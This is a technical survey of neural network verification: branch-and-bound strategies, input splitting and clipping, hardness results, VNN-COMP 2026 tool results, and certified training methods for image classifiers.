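On one set of 235 problems, lookahead raised the number that Marabou solved with BaBSR from 30 to 47. This gain was sensitive to one depth setting, and changing it from 5 to either 4 or 6 reduced the number solved to 36. On networks for handwritten digits, lookahead changed the number solved by between −3 and +11 out of 500. α,β-CROWN, which already used FSB, solved only two more problems in total with lookahead, but it was 15 to 24% faster on average on problems that needed branch and bound. Lookahead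 also adds a fixed amount of time, which slowed one easy problem from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds, although a hard one dropped from 538 to 66 seconds.

A verifier also has to decide which open case to examine next. The order matters mainly when the property is false, because a good order can lead quickly to a counterexample, whereas proving a true property requires closing every case. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) introduces Oliva, which first examines cases that are deep in the tree and have the worst bounds. Oliva was up to 25 times faster than existing methods on digit classifiers and up to 80 times faster on classifiers of small colour photographs, with the largest gains on violated properties.

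Another way to save time is to skip levels of splitting. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that splits several neurons at once and, if the case closes, searches backwards for the shallowest level at which it would have closed. The method reduced average running time by 17 to 30% on 500 problems.

### Splitting the inputs instead

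A verifier can also split the input box into smaller boxes. Smaller input ranges lead to smaller ranges for every neuron, so the relaxation gets tighter throughout the network, whatever activation functions it uses.

Cutting the example's square at x1 = 0 gives upper bounds of 1.33 on the left half and 2.67 on the right. Cutting the right half at x1 = 0.5 gives bounds of 1.8 and 2.4, so three boxes prove the property. Starting with x2 would have required at least four boxes, because both halves would have a bound of 2.67 and need another cut.

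The simplest rule is to cut the longest side of the box. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial for control engineers, usually prefers a "smart" rule that chooses which input to split in a different way, but warns that this does not always help.

Input splitting works well for networks with few inputs. Halving each of the five inputs to an ACAS Xu network once produces 32 boxes, but halving each pixel's range in a 784-pixel image would produce 2^784. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) calls input splitting inefficient for networks with many inputs and splits only ReLUs. ReLU splitting usually suits robustness properties of image networks, while input splitting usually suits properties that cover wide ranges of a few sensor readings.

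Input splitting can also fail to finish when a property holds with no margin. Suppose the example's property were y ≤ 2, where 2 is the exact maximum of y. The three ReLU cases would prove it. But any box with the corner (1, 1) contains inputs on both sides of z2 = 0, so its relaxed bound is slightly above 2, however small the box.

### Discarding regions already proved

A bound that is too loose to prove the property for a whole box may still prove it for part of the box. Zhou and colleagues' Clip-and-Verify method removes that part before continuing.

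In the example, the linear bound over the whole square was y ≤ x1 + 2. This proves y ≤ 2.5 wherever x1 ≤ 0.5, so only inputs with x1 between 0.5 and 1 remain to be checked. In this smaller box, z1 and z2 both lie between −0.5 and 2, and each upper line becomes 0.8·z + 0.4. Adding the two lines gives y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8, which is at most 2.4, so the property is proved without any splitting.

The remaining region is not always a box, so relaxed clipping puts the smallest possible box around it, which takes very little computation. Complete clipping instead uses the exact constraint to recalculate the ranges of individual neurons, with multipliers like those in β-CROWN. Zhou and colleagues compared their solver for this step with Gurobi, limited to ten iterations. Their solver was over 880 times faster and about as accurate.

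The table gives the number of cases and the total time when input splitting is used on three sets of problems. The lsnc problems concern the stability of neural controllers, and the nn4sys problems concern networks used inside computer systems.

| Problems | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 7.15 million; 281 s | 2.56 million; 150 s | 1.53 million; 169 s |
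| lsnc | 142 million; 115 s | 66 million; 98 s | 5.3 million; 84 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million; 1,581 s | 2.3 million; 1,166 s | 2.1 million; 2,846 s |

Complete clipping reduced the number of cases on lsnc by 96% but the running time by only 27%. On nn4sys, it halved the number of cases but nearly doubled the running time. A paper that reports only a reduction in cases may therefore be describing a slower verifier. Across all three sets, the verifier proved only one more property with clipping than without it.

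Clipping made more difference on harder problems. One task was to prove that a neural controller keeps a simulated drone stable over a wide range of starting states. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN had not finished after three days. With complete clipping, it finished in 22 hours after checking 1.1 billion cases.

Clipping also works with ReLU splitting, because a constraint such as z1 ≥ 0 rules out some inputs. For four sets of image problems, Zhou and colleagues give the number of properties proved and an upper limit on how many could be true:

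| Problems | β-CROWN | With BICCOS cutting planes | With cutting planes and clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| cifar10-resnet | 60 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| cifar100 | 119 | 121 | 131 | 168 |
| tinyimagenet | 135 | 138 | 144 | 157 |

### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample can be checked by running the network once. But unless P = NP, no algorithm can find one, or show that none exists, in polynomial time for every network.

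The proof turns a logical formula into a network. The formula consists of clauses with three parts, such as "A or B or not C", and deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause is a well-known NP-complete problem called 3-SAT. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. If q1, q2 and q3 are the values of a clause's three parts, the network computes:

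```
c = 1 − ReLU(1 − (q1 + q2 + q3))
```

For each clause in the formula, the network computes a value c, which is 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 if none is. It then adds up c over all n clauses, and the query is whether the total can equal n. This is possible exactly when some choice of inputs satisfies the whole formula, so a fast verifier would also be a fast solver for 3-SAT.

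The proof must restrict each input to 0 or 1, because a verifier normally allows every value in between. If every input were 0.5, each clause would add up to 1.5 and count as satisfied. For each input, Katz and colleagues add the output ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε), with a small ε, and require it to lie between 0 and ε. This step fails because every x from 0 to 1 meets that requirement. Requiring the output to equal ε repairs the proof, because only x = 0 and x = 1 give that value.

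Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proved that small random errors in the weights do not, in general, make such networks easy to verify, so the difficulty does not come only from precisely arranged weights. The construction uses four ReLUs per clause in a single hidden layer. Its largest output is one third of the maximum number of clauses that can be true together. Rounding the inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, so the construction needs no extra step to force them to those values.

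Soltanalian starts from formulas that either can be satisfied or have at least a tenth of their clauses false under every assignment. The gap between the network's outputs in these two cases grows in proportion to the number of clauses, and random noise of about 0.0005 in every weight is very unlikely to close it. So, under a standard assumption about randomised algorithms, no exact verifier can run in polynomial time on average over noisy versions of each network, for every network.

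Having few inputs helps in theory. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) considers a network with d inputs and ℓ layers, described in N bits. A known algorithm takes about N^((ℓ−1)d) steps, which is polynomial if d and ℓ are fixed. Under another standard assumption, any algorithm's exponent has to grow roughly with the square of ℓ + d. For an ACAS Xu network, N is about 400,000 and the known algorithm's exponent would be at least 25, so it would take far more steps than there are combinations of ReLU states (2^300).

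These results concern the hardest possible networks. Soltanalian states that the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard, and results on ACAS Xu suggest that many are much easier. For property 3, Reluplex needed about 1,240 splits per network on average. Even property 6, which took 50 hours, needed only about 550,000, a negligible fraction of 2^300. But the theorems also mean that a verifier's success on one network does not guarantee success on another, so running the verifier may be the only way to find out how hard a problem is.

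### Recognising a run that will not finish

The number of open cases and the worst bound among them show whether branch and bound is making progress. In a successful run, the worst bound moves steadily towards the threshold and the number of open cases eventually falls. If the number of cases keeps growing while the bound hardly moves, the run is failing.

Splitting normally improves the bound. Ren and colleagues examined α,β-CROWN's search trees on five networks and found that a case's bound was at least as good as its parent's in 96.6 to 99.9% of steps. The size of the improvement gives a rough estimate of how many more levels the tree needs. If the worst bound is 0.5 away from the threshold and each level of splits improves it by 0.02, the tree needs about 25 more levels, which could turn each open case into 33 million. At 0.005 per level, it would need 100 more levels, which could produce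 too many cases for any computer to finish.

One reason a bound can stall is that the tool keeps the hidden neurons' ranges from the start of the run, so each split may improve only the last step of the calculation. Clipping or input splitting can help by narrowing those ranges. Recalculating them in full is slower. For one network with about 6,200 hidden neurons, Zhou and colleagues put the time at 10 seconds per case, compared with 0.3 seconds for updating the ranges over a clipped box.

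The property may also be false, or true by a very small margin. The largest output from any real run so far can indicate this. If the property is y ≤ 2.5 and some input has already produced 2.499, searching directly for a counterexample near that input may be more useful than further splitting.

A verifier can succeed even when a proof needs a large number of cases, as the drone controller's proof shows. With fast bounds and a graphics processor, it can get through a billion cases in a day, provided it resolves them faster than splitting creates new ones.

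## Choosing a verifier and planning the run

Few properties need a search of that size. A short attack refutes many of the false ones, and one round of bounds proves many of the true ones, so it makes sense to run these quick methods first and split into cases only for the properties they leave undecided.

### Attack, bound, then split

An attack looks for a counterexample without trying to prove that none exists. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random allowed input and computes how a small change to each input value would affect the output. It then takes a step towards a violation, moves any value that has left its range back to the nearest limit, and repeats.

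Suppose the property of the two-input network were y ≤ 1.5, and PGD started at (0.2, 0.3) with steps of 0.5. The output there is 0.5, and raising either input raises it. The first step leads to (0.7, 0.8), where y is exactly 1.5. The second leads to (1.2, 1.3), which PGD moves back to (1, 1), a counterexample with y = 2. From (−0.6, 0.1), PGD would make no progress, because both ReLUs output zero there and small changes to the inputs don't change y. The same is true in a quarter of the square, so PGD needs several random starts. With ten, the chance that all of them fail is about one in a million.

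If the attack finds no counterexample, the next stage is to compute linear bounds, first with fixed slopes and then with optimised ones. Only properties that neither stage settles need a complete search. For a large batch, it is better to run each stage on every property before starting the next, because attacking the whole batch can reveal a wrongly scaled input or a badly chosen postcondition within minutes.

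Each stage needs a time limit, and the limit for the complete search can be short. In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) gave each verifier an hour per problem. They then recounted the results for the tools that use graphics processors with a limit of about 77 seconds, to allow for the higher price of the hardware. β-CROWN still solved all but 2 of the 2,247 digit problems it had solved in an hour, and all but 9 of the 1,828 problems with colour photographs. BaDNB lost 115 of 2,332. A first pass of a minute or two per property therefore settles most of what an hour would. Longer runs can be reserved for the few properties that matter most and whose bounds are still improving.

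### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP is the largest regular comparison of verifiers. In 2026 its main track had 24 problem sets, with 3,373 problems on 467 networks. Teams could choose machines with or without a graphics processor, all at about the same cost. A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and "unknown" or a timeout scored zero. A guess therefore raised the expected score only if it was at least 94% likely to be correct. Speed did not affect the score as long as the tool finished within the time limit.

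For each set, the tool with the most points got a score of 100 and the others got a proportional score, with nothing below zero. The ranking adds up these scores. Ladner and colleagues report the following results for the main track:

| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
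| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

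α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 problems, or 94% of the total. The wrong answers include claims of a violation without a valid counterexample, which are much less dangerous than false proofs because running the network exposes them. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples.

NeuralSAT finished a place lower because of the penalty. It gave 94 wrong answers, 86 of them on one set of sentence classifiers, where it scored zero despite solving 963 of 1,080 problems. The other eight were on a set designed to catch unsound verifiers. If it had answered "unknown" all 94 times, its total would have been about 1,866, enough for third place.

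### How far a minimal tool gets

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered SuperSimple as a baseline. It runs PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if none of them settles the property. It never splits into cases, needs no commercial licence, and ran on the machine without a graphics processor. It solved 1,551 problems, or 46%.

Most of its success was with false properties. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. More than half of the problems it solved came from the sentence classifiers, which are small networks with 30 inputs and one hidden layer. On the other 23 sets, it solved 32% of the problems, compared with 91% for α,β-CROWN.

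An engineer with an ordinary batch of properties might do better than that 32%, because the proposers of three image sets had removed problems that CROWN or a similar method could prove easily. On a set of malware classifiers, where nobody reported such filtering, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 problems and came second. All 14 of its wrong answers were on artificial networks that encode logical formulas.

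### Vibecheck

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, mostly using Opus 4.8. It combines zonotopes, star sets, optimised linear bounds and mixed-integer programming with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors. Vibecheck solved 98% as many problems as α,β-CROWN, which a large team has developed over many years, and gave no wrong answers. More than half of the score gap between the two tools came from one set of traffic-sign networks. The same group's older tool, nnenum, finished eleventh.

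Writing a fast, working program from published methods is evidently no longer the main obstacle to building a verifier, so a company with an unusual type of network might now find it worthwhile to build its own. But Bak had already written nnenum and helped to propose three of the 24 problem sets, and is one of the VNN-COMP general chairs. The problems and results from earlier years are also public, so a developer can test each change on thousands of problems that other tools have already solved. Someone without Bak's experience, working on a kind of network that no competition covers, would have a harder time and less evidence that the new tool was sound.

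### What the ranking leaves out

Developers know the competition's networks and properties in advance and can tune their tools for each set. They could not tune for individual problems in 2025, because teams fixed their settings before the final test problems became public (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A new user with a new network has to work without this tuning. NeuralSAT's result may be a better guide to what that user can expect, because its developers do not tune it. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer present ease of use as one of its main strengths.

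The scoring also gives every set the same weight, so a problem in a set of 12 counts 90 times as much as one in a set of 1,080. Tools that enter few sets rank low even if they do well on them. Bright, which supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, entered 11 sets and came seventh, but its total on those 11 was slightly higher than that of PyRAT, which came third overall. For someone choosing a tool, the results on the sets most like their own network are therefore more useful than the overall ranking.

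A verifier can score highly without proving that a property holds. SobolBox samples inputs, searches near the most promising ones for the largest and smallest outputs, and answers "holds" if none of these outputs violates the property. Its developer acknowledges that these answers are unsound. It still earned full marks on two sets, and all 204 of its answers counted as proofs in the results are good guesses of this kind.

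ACT's result on small vision transformers, which are networks that repeatedly weigh parts of their input against each other, is harder to interpret. ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, whereas α,β-CROWN proved 123. The benchmark's proposers had removed the images for which an attack found a counterexample, so it would be very hard to show that a property ACT reported as holding is actually false. On a set of ordinary image classifiers, ACT proved only 35 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. If ACT's answers on the transformers are wrong, they also lowered every other tool's score on that set.

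VNN-COMP tests a network on its own. A separate competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for networks that control a moving system, where each output affects the next input. Sasaki et al. note in the 2026 ARCH-COMP report that the two competitions are complementary. A tool's rank in one is weak evidence of its rank in the other.

### Eight verifiers on 79 networks

König and colleagues ran eight verifiers with their default settings, as a user who had just downloaded them might. They collected 79 image classifiers from earlier papers, 41 for handwritten digits and 38 for small colour photographs, and checked local robustness around 100 images for each. The main experiment used ε = 0.012. Five of the verifiers ran on CPUs and three on GPUs, and the whole study took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

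No tool was best throughout. Among the GPU tools, β-CROWN solved 2,247 of 2,500 problems on ReLU networks for digits, while BaDNB solved 1,188. On the colour photographs, BaDNB solved 2,332 and β-CROWN solved 1,828. The ranking also depended on the perturbation size ε. On digits, Marabou did much worse than most of the other CPU tools when ε was small, but matched or beat them when ε was large.

Combining tools helped even without extra computing time. On the colour photographs, with an hour per problem, Neurify alone solved 915 problems and VeriNet solved 841. Giving each tool half an hour per problem solved 963. On digits, the best such pair solved 1,817, only 18 more than the better of the two tools alone.

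However, the failures suggest that much of this variety comes from which networks each tool could read, rather than from its algorithm. All 1,312 of BaDNB's failures on digits were errors, such as an unsupported network structure, and so were 251 of β-CROWN's 253. On the colour photographs, each of the five tools that ran on ordinary processors stopped with an error on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 problems.

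The study by König and colleagues disagrees with the 2022 competition, where their analysis showed that β-CROWN solved almost everything that any other GPU tool could solve. They attribute the difference to their larger and more varied collection of networks. It may also arise because developers in the competition could fix incompatibilities beforehand, which would make the strongest algorithm look more dominant than it is for an ordinary user.

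The tools in the study are from 2022 or earlier, so its rankings are out of date. Its practical lesson, to test two or three verifiers before planning a long run, still applies. The test involves loading the network into each verifier, checking that the verifier computes the right outputs on a few known inputs, and trying some properties at the ε the application needs.

### What makes a problem hard

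A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet-16, which has 138 million parameters, but left 77 of 200 unsolved on the vision transformers, which have fewer than 80,000. Ladner and colleagues also list a network with only 275 parameters, from a test of whether a controller keeps a simulated drone stable. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck could prove any of its properties.

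The number of unstable neurons predicts verification difficulty better than network size does, because unstable neurons cause the error in the bounds and the need to split. Some of the VGGNet-16 properties allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves most neurons stable however large the network is. The drone properties cover a wide range of states, so even a tiny network can be difficult to verify.

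A problem set called Relusplitter tests this directly. Its proposers take a network and rewrite it so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. For example, suppose a ReLU always receives a positive input z, so that it simply outputs z. One can replace it with

```
ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z) + c
```

which also equals z. If c lies inside the range of z, both new ReLUs are unstable. The answer to every property stays the same, but the verifier has more to do. On a mixture of original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 problems, while NNV solved 57 and SuperSimple 52.

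Difficulty also depends on the network's operations and the property's margin. Transformers multiply computed values together, and relaxing a product can lose more precision than relaxing a ReLU. A property that holds by a wide margin can be proved even with loose bounds. König and colleagues knew of no research establishing which features of a problem best predict its difficulty, so the best test is still a short run. After computing the fast bounds, an engineer can count the unstable neurons and see how far the bound is from the threshold. A few dozen unstable neurons and a small gap are a good sign, but if there are thousands and the gap is large, it may be better to choose a smaller input set before starting a long search.

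### Matching the tool to the problem

These suggestions are based on the 2026 results and the developers' descriptions of their tools. The competition's usual graphics processor (GPU) had 24 GB of memory.

| Network | Inputs | Property | Where to start | Licence and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, fully connected ReLU | 2 to 10 | Rules over wide ranges | Input splitting: α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, Vibecheck | GPU; PyRAT is closed-source but free for academic research |
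| ReLU image classifier | Hundreds to about 10,000 | Local robustness | Linear bounds with ReLU splitting: α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck; NeuralSAT without tuning | GPU; Gurobi, though α,β-CROWN needs it only for some problems |
| Very large convolutional classifier | About 150,000 | Small changes to one or more pixels | Linear bounds: α,β-CROWN | GPU |
| Transformer, or network with sigmoids or sines | Tens to thousands | Robustness, limits on error | Bounds and splitting for general functions: α,β-CROWN | GPU; Gurobi for some problems |
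| Two versions of one network | 5 each | Equivalence | Tools that read VNN-LIB 2.0: α,β-CROWN, PyRAT | GPU |
| Network with weights of only +1 or −1 | Thousands | Local robustness | Attacks: α,β-CROWN | GPU |
| Controller in a feedback loop | Few | Behaviour over time | Zonotopes or star sets: CORA, NNV | MATLAB |
| Small ReLU network, no GPU available | Few | Rules over wide ranges | SuperSimple, then star sets with splitting: nnenum | No paid licence |

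For networks with weights of +1 or −1, the best approach supported by the competition results is to search for counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found them for 36 of the 45 traffic-sign properties, but no tool proved any of the others. nnenum solved 183 of the 186 ACAS Xu problems without a graphics processor, but it gave one wrong answer there and 57 elsewhere.

On large networks, NNV and its Python successor n2v can also switch to a statistical method that guarantees the result only with a stated probability. A user who needs a proof should check which method produced the result.

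## Training a network so that it can be verified

Every method so far takes the network as given. Developers who control the training can also make the network easier for the verifier to check, and this can matter more than the choice of verifier. In Salman and colleagues' tests, the triangle relaxation proved robustness for far more images on a network trained with linear bounds than on one trained on adversarial examples.

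### Robustness that nobody can prove

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the training examples. For a classifier, let mᵢ be the score of the right class minus the score of wrong class i. The usual loss is ln(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ)), which shrinks as the mᵢ grow. This loss depends only on the examples themselves, and it does not discourage large weights that cancel each other out or neurons whose inputs lie close to zero. These cause the wide bounds and unstable neurons that make verifiers fail.

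Adversarial training computes the loss on attacked inputs. For each training image, projected gradient descent (PGD) searches within a distance ε for the altered image with the highest loss, and the training step then reduces the loss on that image. PGD may miss the worst image, so the loss it finds is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

Networks trained this way resist attacks well. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), the best one for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, reaches 74% accuracy under attack after training on 300 million generated images. But verifiers can prove very little about such networks. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) tested one on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, which lets each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, change by up to 2. The network resisted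 a standard set of attacks on 73% of the test images. With up to ten minutes per image, branch and bound proved the network both correct and robust on only 1.2% of the first 500 images. At ε = 8/255, the attacks failed on 42% of images, and branch and bound could not prove robustness for any.

The result was less extreme on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. At ε = 1/255, the network resisted attacks on 34% of images, and the verifier proved 17% robust. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports that its verifier proved none of the first ten images robust on a similar network, even with 1,000 seconds for each. Ten images are too few to contradict De Palma, since even if 17% of images are provable, a sample of ten would include none of them about 15% of the time.

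### Training on interval bounds

Certified training replaces the attack with a bound. The simplest version uses interval arithmetic to compute a lower bound on each mᵢ over the whole ε-box around a training image, then puts these bounds into the same loss to get an upper bound on the worst-case loss. If every lower bound is above zero, the network is provably robust within that box.

A variant of the two-input network shows a training step. Let m be the score for class A minus the score for class B:

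```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + w·x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − w·x2)
m  = h1 + h2 − 1
```

Suppose w = 1, the training example is (1, 0) with class A, and ε = 0.4. Both ReLUs are active throughout the box, so m is 2·x1 − 1. This is never below 0.2, so the network is robust there. But interval arithmetic gives each neuron a lower bound of 0.6 − 0.4w = 0.2, and the resulting lower bound on m is −0.6, which is too low to prove robustness.

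Adversarial training would leave w unchanged, because the worst real value of m is 0.2 whether w is 1 or 0. The interval bound on m is 0.2 − 0.8w, so interval training reduces w. With a step size of 1, and the other weights fixed for simplicity, two steps are enough for a proof:

| | w | Lower bound on m | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | −0.60 | 1.04 |
| After one step | 0.48 | −0.19 | 0.79 |
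| After two steps | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.61 |

Inside the box, the network's output is unchanged and only the bound has improved. But x2 now has almost no effect on the output, which changes the network's answers elsewhere. At (0, 2), m has dropped from 1 to −0.91, so the answer has changed from A to B. If the true class of (0, 2) is A, the change that made the proof at (1, 0) possible has also made the network misclassify (0, 2).

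In a deep network, the interval bounds are initially so wide that training on them directly is unstable. Developers therefore start with the ordinary loss and a tiny ε, then gradually shift to the interval loss and increase ε over many passes through the data. Some later work dropped the gradual shift between losses, but *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) found that plain interval training does much better with it.

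### Why loose bounds often train better

Linear bounds are exact when every neuron is stable, so they would have proved the example at the start. Despite this advantage, networks trained with linear bounds usually end up worse than networks trained with intervals.

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) attributes this to how the bounds react to small changes in the weights. A training step follows the gradient of the loss, so it works badly if the loss jumps. Interval bounds change smoothly, but CROWN's bounds jump because its rule switches a neuron's lower line from slope 0 to slope 1 when u reaches |l|. If l is −2 and u rises from 1.99 to 2, the lowest point of that line drops from 0 to −2. The zonotope method DeepZ has no such jumps, but its bounds are so sensitive to the weights early in training that it also does badly.

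Training also tightens the intervals. They are loose where large terms cancel, and training can reduce the interval loss only by removing those cancellations, as happened with w. Even a crude method then gives useful bounds on the trained network, but training rules out functions that need such cancellations.

### Mixing attacks and bounds

MTL-IBP, a method from *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), reduces this price by mixing the two losses:

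```
loss = (1 − α)·(loss on the attacked input) + α·(loss from interval bounds)
```

Setting α to 0 gives adversarial training, and setting it to 1 gives interval training. In the example, the first step with an α of 0.1 would reduce w by 0.05 instead of 0.52, so the network could keep using x2 longer. SABR, a related method, computes interval bounds over a smaller box around the attacked input.

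The mixed loss is not a bound, so a low value does not prove anything about the network. Developers have to check the finished network with a complete verifier, which can also prove cases that intervals cannot.

α is often very small. Melis and colleagues varied it between 0.0005 and 0.05 for a similar loss on TinyImageNet. As α fell, accuracy on clean and attacked images rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. Running a fast verifier on a few hundred images during training is worthwhile because clean and attacked accuracy alone would not reveal the collapse.

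### The accuracy of provable networks

Ladner and colleagues describe six networks that Kaulen trained with MTL-IBP for the 2026 competition. For each network, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds to check each of 10,000 test images. CNN-7 is a seven-layer convolutional network, and the wide version has more neurons in each layer. The last column gives the share of remaining images, which the network classifies correctly but for which a counterexample exists, assuming every check that did not time out gave a definite answer.

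| Images and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out | Correct but not robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 10.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 10.76% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 20.36% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 21.82% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 11.04% |
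| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 9.53% |

Training a network for verification lowers its standard accuracy. De Palma's adversarially trained CNN-7 classified 88% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at 2/255 and 78% at 8/255, compared with 84% and 57% for the networks trained for verification here. Many correct answers also still lack a proof. At 2/255, a system that acted only on proved answers would have to pass at least a sixth of all images to a person or a backup even though the network had classified them correctly. At 8/255, most of the gap between standard and certified accuracy comes from real counterexamples, so a better verifier would hardly narrow it.

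Certified accuracy also describes only the test set, so a user has to run the verifier on each new image to find out whether it can be certified. As Brau and colleagues stress, even a certificate does not show that the network's answer is correct.

Across the six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 checks timed out, using about 35 days of computing time. Kaulen concludes that complete verification has become a major bottleneck for certified training. The wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 supports this. Its certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the standard network's, but would have been two points higher if every unfinished check had ended in a proof.

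Verification time is less of a bottleneck when comparing training methods. Kaulen and colleagues reduced the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds and the comparison between methods came out the same, while the total time for MTL-IBP at a perturbation radius of 2/255 fell from 1,311 to 208 hours. They recommend training networks for which quick verification is enough, rather than spending ever more time on the last few images.

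### Newer methods and stalled progress

Two newer methods use an adversarially trained network as a teacher. In De Palma's CC-Dist, the student network learns to match the values in the teacher's last hidden layer. In AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, the student is given the attacked image and learns to match the teacher's class probabilities for the clean one. Both add an interval loss so that the student's robustness can still be proved. The table gives standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy. The MTL-IBP figures are for the standard-width networks above, and the rest come from Melis and colleagues' comparison.

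| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds only | 67.5%, 56.0% | 48.5%, 35.3% | 26.8%, 19.8% |
| MTL-IBP, 2026 networks | 83.5%, 66.0% | 57.2%, 35.5% | 41.2%, 27.8% |
| CC-Dist | 81.6%, 64.6% | 55.1%, 35.5% | 43.8%, 27.9% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2%, 65.1% | 53.7%, 35.8% | 40.1%, 28.2% |
| SortNet | 67.7%, 56.9% | 54.8%, 40.4% | 25.7%, 18.2% |

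At radius 8/255, the newest methods for ReLU networks certify barely half a percentage point more than interval training alone, although their standard accuracy is higher. Kaulen and colleagues also found that progress had stalled. SortNet, which does best at this radius, uses a special architecture instead of a ReLU network.

Small differences in this table mean little, because tuning can matter more than the method. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist with AD-CERT's settings, its certified accuracy at 2/255 was 59.8%, almost five points below De Palma's own result. Researchers also commonly tune these methods on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, every method did worse, so accuracy on new data is likely to be somewhat lower than the table shows.

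### Pruning, architecture and retraining

Pruning removes weights or neurons that seem to contribute little. Setting w to 0 in the example would have allowed an immediate proof but produced the same wrong answer at (0, 2). Average accuracy may barely change if this kind of damage affects only a rare class, so developers should compare the accuracy for each class before and after pruning. The product also has to run the pruned version of the network.

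A smaller network has fewer neurons to split, but it may be too small for the task. Low accuracy on both the training and test images is a sign of this. A smaller network also doesn't always have higher certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, the wide network above had the higher certified accuracy despite more timeouts.

Another approach limits how fast the network's outputs can change. A network's Lipschitz constant L is the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. For an affine step, the constant is the largest factor by which the weights can stretch a vector, and for a ReLU it is 1. The product of the constants over all layers is an upper limit for the whole network. If developers keep every layer's constant at 1 or below, a single run of the network on an input gives a certificate. If the top score leads the runner-up by m, no change to the input smaller than m/(L·√2)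 in straight-line distance can alter the answer.

Brau and colleagues compared two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network had a lead of 10.2, but changing the image by a distance of about 0.07 was enough to erase it. A network with L = 1 had a certified distance of 0.24. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a ball of that radius contains a box with an ε of only about 1.1/255, so certificates for the two kinds of distance are not directly comparable.

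If training makes a network smooth without also enlarging the top score's lead over the others, the certified distances are correct but too close to zero to be useful. Plotting them against the errors expected in the input reveals this. The attention layers in transformers need a different design because they have no finite Lipschitz constant. The program that computes the Lipschitz constant L can also be wrong. One common algorithm approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the certified distance too large. Attacking inputs within their certified distance can expose such errors, since a single successful attack proves that the certificate is false.

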